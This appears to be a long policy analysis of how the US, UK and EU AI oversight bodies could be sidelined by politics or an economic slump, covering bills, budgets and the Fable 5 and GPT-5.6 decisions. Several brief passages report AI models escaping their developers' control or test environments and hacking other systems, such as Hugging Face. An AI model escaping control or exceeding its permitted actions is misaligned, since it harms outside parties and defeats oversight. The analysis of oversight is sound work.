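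### Who decided on Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everybody. He takes no firm position on whether the decision was right, but objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

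The center seems to have tested Fable a few days earlier, but the tests had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick competing for influence over the president. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. The center also had only a small part in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

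The center faced little political pressure over these decisions because the people making them did not need its agreement. Nobody in the government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. Protecting its director from dismissal would have kept its findings honest, but the White House could still have ignored them.

### Money, and a new reporting line

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about a seventieth of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget. A $10 million loan over two years from a federal fund for technology projects brings the center's yearly total to about $15 million. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three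 times the center's. ABC News leaves out the loan and puts the funding ratio at eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The center has a low budget, and in July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that it "can certainly benefit from more resources," since the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has sponsored several AI oversight bills, told Kratsios that the center would need close to $100 million a year.

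The White House responded to a run of such incidents by tightening its own control. In September Trump agreed on a voluntary safety pact with the leading developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and asked them for "tremendous self-policing." The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. In early October he formed a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so his report should arrive in early February 2027.

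In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and its distance from the White House did achieve little in June. But an informal arrangement leaves no record of what the White House asked for, and the center's reports are now secret too, so outsiders could not detect any interference.

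The center's part in the accord remains undefined. Transformer reported in the summer that the center would have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for models, but by November the administration had not said how it would check that developers kept their promises. In early December the Super Intelligence Force, rather than the center, set the first deadline, telling developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

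### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have proposed either establishing the center in law or creating a new regulator in the same department. None of their proposals has been enacted. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Obernolte, is the most modest of the bills. It would write the center into law inside NIST, with roughly its present duties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

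Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would move the center out of NIST and let it write rules and license private auditors to check developers' safety practices. It would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Most Democrats would not accept that, and the sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill.

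In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Trahan issued a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support.

Two more bills followed. On 19 November the California Democrat Sara Jacobs and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

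The table compares the proposals. For the last three, it follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a dash marks a point that their comparison does not cover.

| Proposal | Who appoints the head | Term and removal | Money | Publication | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June) | Commerce secretary | No fixed term, no limit on dismissal | $20 million a year authorized for 2027–2032 | Director may publish tests | None |
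| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Commerce secretary | None in the sponsors' summary | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees | Developers must publish safety plans and reports on their models | None in Bullock's account |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce secretary | No fixed term, no limit on dismissal | No appropriation | Developers must publish safety plans, model reports and audits, with redactions | Commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
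| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | – | – | – | – | Government may block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (December) | – | – | – | – | No advanced model may be released without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | – | – | – | – | Commerce secretary may block a release or issue an emergency halt |

An authorization only permits Congress to spend a sum, and Congress decides in a separate vote each year how much the center gets. Even if Congress passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, it could still give the center $10 million.

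### Dismissals and empty posts

None of the bills introduced or drafted by July would have kept Burns in the job. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months of passage (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026). But it sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves, so it would not have ended the vacancy after Fall's resignation. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the director under the Great American AI Act simply as an appointee of the secretary.

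The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention the center and gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. One line in the bill's definitions creates the post and has the secretary appoint the holder. Other under secretaries of commerce need the Senate's approval. Requiring Senate approval for this post would not have stopped the White House from dismissing somebody like Burns, but the administration would have had to defend its next choice in public.

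The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from protecting that under secretary from dismissal, since the job involves writing binding rules and licensing auditors. The director in the AI Security and Innovation Act would have no regulatory or enforcement power and would test American models under voluntary agreements. A fixed term and a rule against dismissal without cause would have a better chance in court for the director, but the bill includes neither. Congress may have missed an opportunity to add them, since the bill had unanimous support in committee, although it would still have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

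Under the MONITOR Act, a vacant director's post could hurt developers, who lost nothing from the lack of a director in 2026. If they needed approval to sell a model, they would press the president to fill the job quickly, unless the law treated a missed deadline as approval. The president could still appoint someone who approves every model.

The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department. A president could then pressure the regulator through the secretary, unless the bills' final texts limit dismissals and the courts accept those limits.

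### Publication

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have helped a little with the halt in June. It would let the director publish the center's tests "as the Director determines appropriate," subject to NIST's usual internal review. The White House would have had to persuade the director or dismiss one who refused, and a dismissal would have been more visible than an instruction. A duty to publish within a set time would have given the director a much stronger reason to refuse.

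The bill would also bar the center from publishing information that a developer had shared unless the developer consented, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It is unclear whether these limits cover the center's own measurements of a model, and a nervous official could easily decide that they do. The limits would make developers more willing to cooperate, which matters because the center cannot compel them to.

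The FRONTIER Act would instead put the duty to publish on developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time they release it. Larger ones would also have to publish a yearly audit, with redactions for trade secrets or security. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, and either the US attorney general or state attorneys general could sue for them. The White House could not stop these reports by instructing one small office. If the US attorney general declined to sue a developer that had stopped publishing, a state could still do so.

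But a developer's report on its own model is a poor substitute for a government test. The FRONTIER Act would not have restored the comparisons with Chinese models that Budd valued, because the center's staff produced those. The Great American AI Act would only partly close this gap. It would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for developers' reports, and auditors would check the practices behind them, but Bullock notes that the draft does not clearly require a developer to act on its auditor's findings.

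The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. These evaluators would know far more than the center does now, but the public would benefit directly only if the final text required the government to publish their findings. The MONITOR Act would make a missing approval hard to hide, because the model would not go on sale by its planned date.

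### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have included the center in the June discussions. It requires the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and it allows the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials could still have ignored Fall or settled the matter informally, outside any such process. The Great American AI Act would have given the center more authority over auditors, but it contained no replacement for the export controls.

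The July FRONTIER Act would have changed the procedure most. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

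These rules would have helped Anthropic by giving it a written reason and somewhere to contest it. They would not have helped the center, because the secretary could act without its advice. The administration might also have avoided the procedure by arguing that it restricted Fable to keep it from foreigners, not because of an imminent catastrophe.

These safeguards would do little if the secretary failed to act. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the sponsors' summary includes no requirement that the secretary explain a decision not to act. The bill also defines adequate safety as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue during a slump that jobs and growth count as benefits. The under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which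 models and companies the law covers, so an appointee sympathetic to developers could exempt some of them without a vote in Congress.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's present approach into a formal licensing system. A license would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a known procedure in place of a dispute among presidential advisers, but it would also have given those advisers more power over the companies. A White House that removed a director partly out of dislike for his former employer might use an approval rule against that employer's products. A disfavored developer might therefore be safer under the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, which require the government to give evidence, than under licensing by an official whom the president can dismiss at will.

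Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block a release, and the center could require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human control. These powers would make the center relevant, but they would also give the White House a much stronger reason to direct it, and the center's staff already report there informally. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The three latest proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could keep enforcing its own rules if the president stopped the federal regulator from acting.

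### Money

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million for the center, twice its current appropriation and about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The figure comes from a House rule that bars a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Obernolte offered an amendment in committee for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also let the secretary hire up to 15 experts on special terms and pay them as much as the vice president, which would ease the recruitment problem Kratsios described. But the whole section would expire after five years, and unless Congress renewed it, the center would again have no statute.

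The Great American AI Act would have raised the center's funding to the British level and added fees, though only for three years. Bullock thinks Congress should pay for such capacity before the need arises, because a government cannot assemble the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. He concedes that much depends on how seriously the Commerce Department takes the work, and that Lutnick has generally sounded skeptical about AI safety.

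The July FRONTIER Act would have given a new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, with no appropriation and no special power to hire. The office would have been about as weak as the center is now, and a commerce secretary could have made it fail just by refusing it staff.

In the summer Bullock told Transformer that a frightening incident might produce sudden interest in strengthening the center. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face came soon afterwards, and the bills got stronger, but the center's allocation was still $10 million in November. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, developers would not face its main requirements until July 2028, four months before the next presidential election.

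## The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute has no founding statute either, but it has grown under three prime ministers and kept publishing when the American center stopped. The European AI Office has strong legal powers but is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Both answer to politicians who want AI companies to invest.

### An institute made by ministers

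The British government announced a task force on advanced AI models in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The government created the institute without legislation, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), so ministers could also change its purpose without legislation.

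On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's scope no longer included bias, discrimination and broader harms to society. Rost counts two changes to the institute's mandate in its first 15 months.

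The narrower mandate may be the better one. Tucker's tests favor bodies with a clear goal, and it is easier to measure whether a model helps somebody build a weapon than whether it treats people fairly. Araujo and his colleagues report that some critics think such institutes neglect fairness, while others think they neglect innovation. But a minister who can narrow a mandate in a conference speech can widen it just as easily, for instance by adding a duty to promote British AI companies.

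No statute sets the terms of the UK AI Security Institute's leaders or limits their dismissal. In September 2026 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). According to Transformer, such links to government help explain why the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. They also mean that Leung vouches for the institute's tests while advising the prime minister, who might dislike the results.

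### How fragile is it?

Rost rates the institute as "failing" on its power to correct AI systems, because it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. Rost rates its resilience as "strained" because nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the facts behind them are not in dispute.

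The UK institute's record looks much stronger. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, included £120 million for it in a package announced before the Budget (Ingham, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026). The AI minister said in a speech that month that the institute employs more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American center.

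The UK AI Security Institute has also kept publishing. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require ten years' experience. In May 2026 it published tests showing that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly fivefold a year. The AI minister quoted that result to Parliament in September (Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026)). The same statement lists the institute, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organizations that had reported an AI agent going beyond what its operators intended, which suggests that the institute is probably not hiding much.

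The institute's growth shows that ministers value it, but not what would happen if they stopped. Most of its published work concerns models made by foreign companies, so its findings have caused British ministers little trouble and have sometimes helped them make their case. Hungary's Fiscal Council got into trouble by criticizing the government's budget. The nearest equivalent for the institute would be a bad result for a system that ministers had just bought, or for a company whose investment they had just announced, and it does not seem to have faced that yet.

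The UK institute's funding is somewhat safer than the American center's, because the 2025 spending review sets ministries' day-to-day budgets until spring 2029. But the review sets only each ministry's total, and ministers decide how much goes to the institute, which no law requires them to keep. The chancellor's October package was also mostly about growth. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), put helping British AI firms expand ahead of protecting the country from threats.

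### Seventeen days without new models

The institute was most vulnerable in its access to models, and the pressure came from Washington. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. He also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

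Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the British government said the institute was testing the latest models.

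Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, so in this case a foreign government seems to have been the obstacle. Discussions of the institute usually focus on a different risk, that developers will lose interest in cooperating. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the length of the episode at 17 days and concludes that the institute can't take early access for granted.

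A law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give companies a reason to cooperate and to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. But if the White House still refused, British firms would have to wait for a model that their competitors abroad were already using. A minister worried about growth would be tempted to waive the test.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access and do more to build up Britain's "assurance" industry, the firms that check AI systems for others. The government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this change of role would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. It would also give the institute a stake in the success of firms whose methods it ought to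 judge impartially.

### Regulators told to help growth

British ministers have already put pressure on regulators they consider a drag on the economy. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and two senior colleagues wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to raise growth. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, left less than halfway through a five-year term after ministers decided he was not focused enough on growth. They replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, who was at first a temporary appointment. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said Bokkerink had made way for somebody who shared the government's strategic direction.

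The UK's competition authority had just received new powers over the largest technology companies, so choosing Gurr, an Amazon veteran, as its chair looked bad. But in October 2025, under him, the authority used those powers to bring Google's search business and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under special supervision. The chair does not control the independent panels that decide the authority's in-depth merger cases. Ministers also had a fair point that voters blame them for weak growth and cannot vote out a competition regulator.

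Still, the fixed term gave Bokkerink little protection because he agreed to go, so no court had to consider whether ministers could have dismissed him. Argentina's governors similarly used to offer their resignations when a minister changed. The AI Security Institute's directors have no statutory term.

### Proposals to put the institute in law

According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Starmer's government once planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, a public body with its own leadership outside the ministry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supported that step but opposed making the AI institute a regulator, arguing that it would then lose its standing as a trusted technical body.

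The bill did not appear, and in October 2025 a government minister, when asked in the House of Lords about giving the institute binding powers, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). On 23 September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration," without promising a bill. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That could bring the institute more information, but it would not establish the institute in law.

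In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee also said that decisions about how much risk to accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

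That would divide the work roughly as Britain does in monetary policy, where ministers set the goal and experts work independently toward it. The institute could then report honestly that a model exceeded the accepted level of risk, and a minister who wanted to allow it anyway would have to say so. A statute alone would help less. British governments usually control the House of Commons, as Orbán's controlled Hungary's parliament, and can repeal laws they dislike, though they would have to do so in public.

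### The AI Office inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 with €46.5 million in initial funding, according to Araujo and his colleagues. The AI Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of its rules for general-purpose models, and the office does that work. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, have them restricted or withdrawn from the market, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

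EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister cannot legally order the AI Office to treat a local company leniently. But nothing comparable protects the office from the Commission itself. Its head is a Commission official, and the commissioner above that official is also responsible for making Europe attractive to AI companies. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it supervises are based.

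The AI Act requires more independence of the national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems. They must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias." This is weaker than EU data protection law, which requires "complete independence," and the act sets no fixed terms for the authorities' heads and no limits on dismissing them. The heads also can't challenge their dismissal directly before the EU court, as Latvia's central bank governor did when he won his job back.

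Rost reports that 14 of the 27 EU member states had named no authority by the August 2025 deadline. A government that has not set up an authority does not need to pressure one to get lenient enforcement.

The act's scientific panel has the clearest protection. Its members are experts who must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The office may then investigate but does not have to. An alert would at least make inaction a deliberate choice that somebody might later have to explain. The panel's weakness is that the Commission selects its members and the act does not require the Commission to publish their alerts.

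### The digital omnibus

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By 2025 European companies and several governments were asking for a delay. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in an influential 2024 report that EU rules were holding back European technology firms. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late.

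In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Under its AI part, the high-risk duties would apply once the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys. Parliament and the member states disliked the uncertainty, and in the spring of 2026 they agreed to make the two dates fixed deadlines. This gave companies 16 more months for systems not built into products. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The proposal would also have given the AI Office the added task of supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model.

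The delay had a decent justification, because companies can hardly follow unfinished standards. It also went through elected politicians in public, with far more scrutiny than American savings and loan regulators faced when they spared insolvent firms. But the Commission, which had asked for the standards and was responsible for much of the enforcement, also proposed the postponement. A regulator outside the Commission could have objected in public if it thought the delay too long, but the AI Office, as part of the Commission, was in no position to do so.

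### The first big cases

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

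The cases will test whether the Commission is willing to enforce the AI Act, though they may be decided on legal grounds first. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If the Commission drops the cases for that reason and publishes its reasoning, outsiders can check the argument. But if the cases simply stall during a trade dispute with Washington, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the cause was legal or diplomatic.

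Opening an investigation is also easier than penalizing a company. The European AI Office has had its powers for four months, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, looked independent until Wirecard collapsed. A fine, or an order to withdraw a model that European businesses use every day, would be much stronger evidence of the office's independence.

### What one politician could undo

| | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
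|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set by ministers, who narrowed it in 2025 | Set by the AI Act, which only Parliament and the member states can amend |
| Appointments | Chosen within government, with no statutory terms | Commission officials, with no special protection for the head |
| Money | Allocated by ministers within multiyear budgets | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Publication | Publishes regularly, with no legal duty to do so | Commission must publish a list of the riskiest general-purpose models, but not its tests |
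| Power over a model | None | Can lead to restriction, withdrawal or a fine |

A British minister who turned against the institute could replace its leaders, change its focus and stop its reports within a day, much as the Trump administration did with the American center. Some of its work would survive. Inspect, its software for testing models, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that testers in several countries already use it. Staff would be harder to keep because AI companies pay more.

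A commissioner could not quickly cancel developers' duties or abolish the office's powers. It would be easier to weaken enforcement by moving the head of the office to another post, leaving an alert from the scientific panel unanswered, or letting an investigation stall. National authorities could not take over, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. One commissioner may therefore be able to prevent a large fine by not acting, although imposing it would normally require a majority of the 27 commissioners.

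## How an economic crisis would reach an AI oversight body

No AI oversight body has been through a deep recession. The British, American and European bodies were all created after the pandemic slump. Predictions of how they would fare therefore have to be inferred from what happened to other agencies and from what ministers and companies would stand to gain. A crisis could reach these bodies through budget cuts, a general recession, a collapse of the AI industry, or a government that has its own money in AI companies, and these could easily happen together.

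### How much the economy depends on AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with business investment growing at 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Estimates of AI's share of growth vary a lot. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts it at a third. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). That would be more than half of the 2.3% growth that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects for the United States this year.

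The economist Menzie Chinn gets a much lower figure in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, the server adds $1 million to investment, and statisticians subtract $1 million as an import. By Chinn's figures, investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips took away. He leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, so the true contribution is probably above zero.

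Politicians may care more about effects that this calculation misses. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Baker (2026) argues that consumer spending has been strong largely because share prices have risen. Seven technology companies with large AI investments make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 index, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Construction also relies on AI. Baker notes that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, which means many builders would have trouble finding other work if data center projects stopped.

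The industry has also borrowed heavily. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds issued by financially solid companies. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and promises to buy equipment, exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

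### Austerity

When a government has to borrow less, its finance ministry usually asks every department for savings. The Bank of England says public debt is rising relative to GDP around the world, which leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. Bond yields in several advanced economies are near their highest in almost two decades. The Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing interest rates up, so it may also be adding to the pressure for cuts.

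Closing an AI safety institute would save very little, about $15 million a year in the American case. But a department that has to cut its budget by 10% looks for spending that no law requires and few voters would miss, and the American and British institutes both fit that description.

The first cut would probably attract little attention. About a third of the US center's money comes from a two-year loan, and officials could let it run out without a vote in Congress or an announcement. In Britain, ministers could freeze hiring or move some of the institute's money to another program in the same ministry. The testers with the best job offers from developers would probably leave first. After that the institute would test fewer models or test them less thoroughly, though its published reports might look much the same for a year.

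After the financial crisis, Britain's 2010 spending review cut government funding for the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, by 35% over four years. In 2011 ministers told it to make a third fewer planned inspections. Deaths at work did not rise in the next few years, so ministers could fairly say that the cuts had done little visible harm. Nobody could judge a cut to an AI institute this way, because the worst accidents it is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened.

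Austerity also gives governments a reason to use more AI. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe British police forces that face rising demand with shrinking budgets, and cite a government estimate that fully digitizing public services could save more than £45 billion a year. They want the police to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence of its safety. If an institute endorsed that pause during a budget crisis, it would be asking the finance ministry to give up savings the ministry might already have counted.

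### An ordinary recession

In a recession, ministers look for ways to raise growth without spending money, and relaxing a rule costs the treasury nothing at first. AI rules would be an obvious place to look because AI is already supporting growth. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% this year despite an oil shock, as strong AI investment makes up for higher energy prices (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). But by the IMF's count, 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A government left out of the boom might relax its rules to attract data centers, and one that already has them might do the same to keep them.

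In an economic crisis, governments would probably start by postponing AI rules, since they have already done so without a recession. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and a recession that year would bring requests for another delay. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, so regulators would more likely be lenient by investigating slowly. The US has no binding federal rules of this kind to postpone, but Congress could quietly drop the bills that would create them.

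The economic argument for leniency is stronger in a recession. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centers have squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. When the economy is busy, delaying a data center frees builders and equipment for other work. In a recession they might stand idle, so the same delay would cost the economy more.

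It is hard to find evidence that safety rules hold back much investment. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for more than two weeks and had OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, yet investment in computing equipment surged over the next three months. This is weak evidence, because the restrictions were short and companies had probably ordered much of the equipment before the restrictions began. A year-long ban on new models might have a very different effect.

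### A slump in AI itself

According to the IMF, a slump could start if investors came to expect less from AI. Companies would then invest less, and share prices could fall abruptly, first at AI companies and then elsewhere. Share prices have already been somewhat volatile. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

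In a crisis, an AI developer's prospects would fall faster than its costs. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had taken in tens of billions of dollars in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money on computers and energy. If investors stopped providing more money, a developer would have to sell more, sooner.

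A struggling AI developer would probably start by asking for a little more time, such as a later audit or permission to release one model before the regulator finished testing it. Its suppliers and lenders would back the request. Because the financing is circular, some of them are also its investors or customers, and they would lose money in more than one way if it failed. A finance ministry worried about the lenders might then call the regulator. Under similar pressure in the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent savings and loan associations keep operating.

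A company close to bankruptcy has less reason to be careful. Suppose releasing a new model would earn its developer $10 billion, but with a 5% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company and cost the public $400 billion. A healthy company worth $300 billion should hold the model back, because its expected loss of $15 billion is larger than its expected gain of $9.5 billion. The owners of a company that is already worth nothing can only gain from the release. The expected cost to the public is $20 billion in both cases. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, and it implies that a regulator should be strictest with the companies that most need relief.

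The finance ministry might still have a reason to support strict tests. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named weaker public trust as one of the things that could turn AI investment into a threat to financial stability. An accident after a hasty release could weaken that trust and deepen the slump for every developer. But the developer that released the model would keep the revenue and bear only part of the losses, so companies acting separately would still press for relief from the tests.

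International banking rules agreed after 2008 let supervisors require banks to build up extra capital in good times, which the banks can use in bad ones. This makes sense for banks because capital is there to absorb losses, but it doesn't carry over directly to AI safety tests, which aren't a reserve that developers can draw on. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the idea by tying safeguards to how fast AI abilities are growing, whatever the economy is doing. Safeguards would relax in a slump only if AI progress also slowed. Even that is debatable, because slower progress would not make the models already in use any safer.

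### A government that owns, taxes or relies on AI companies

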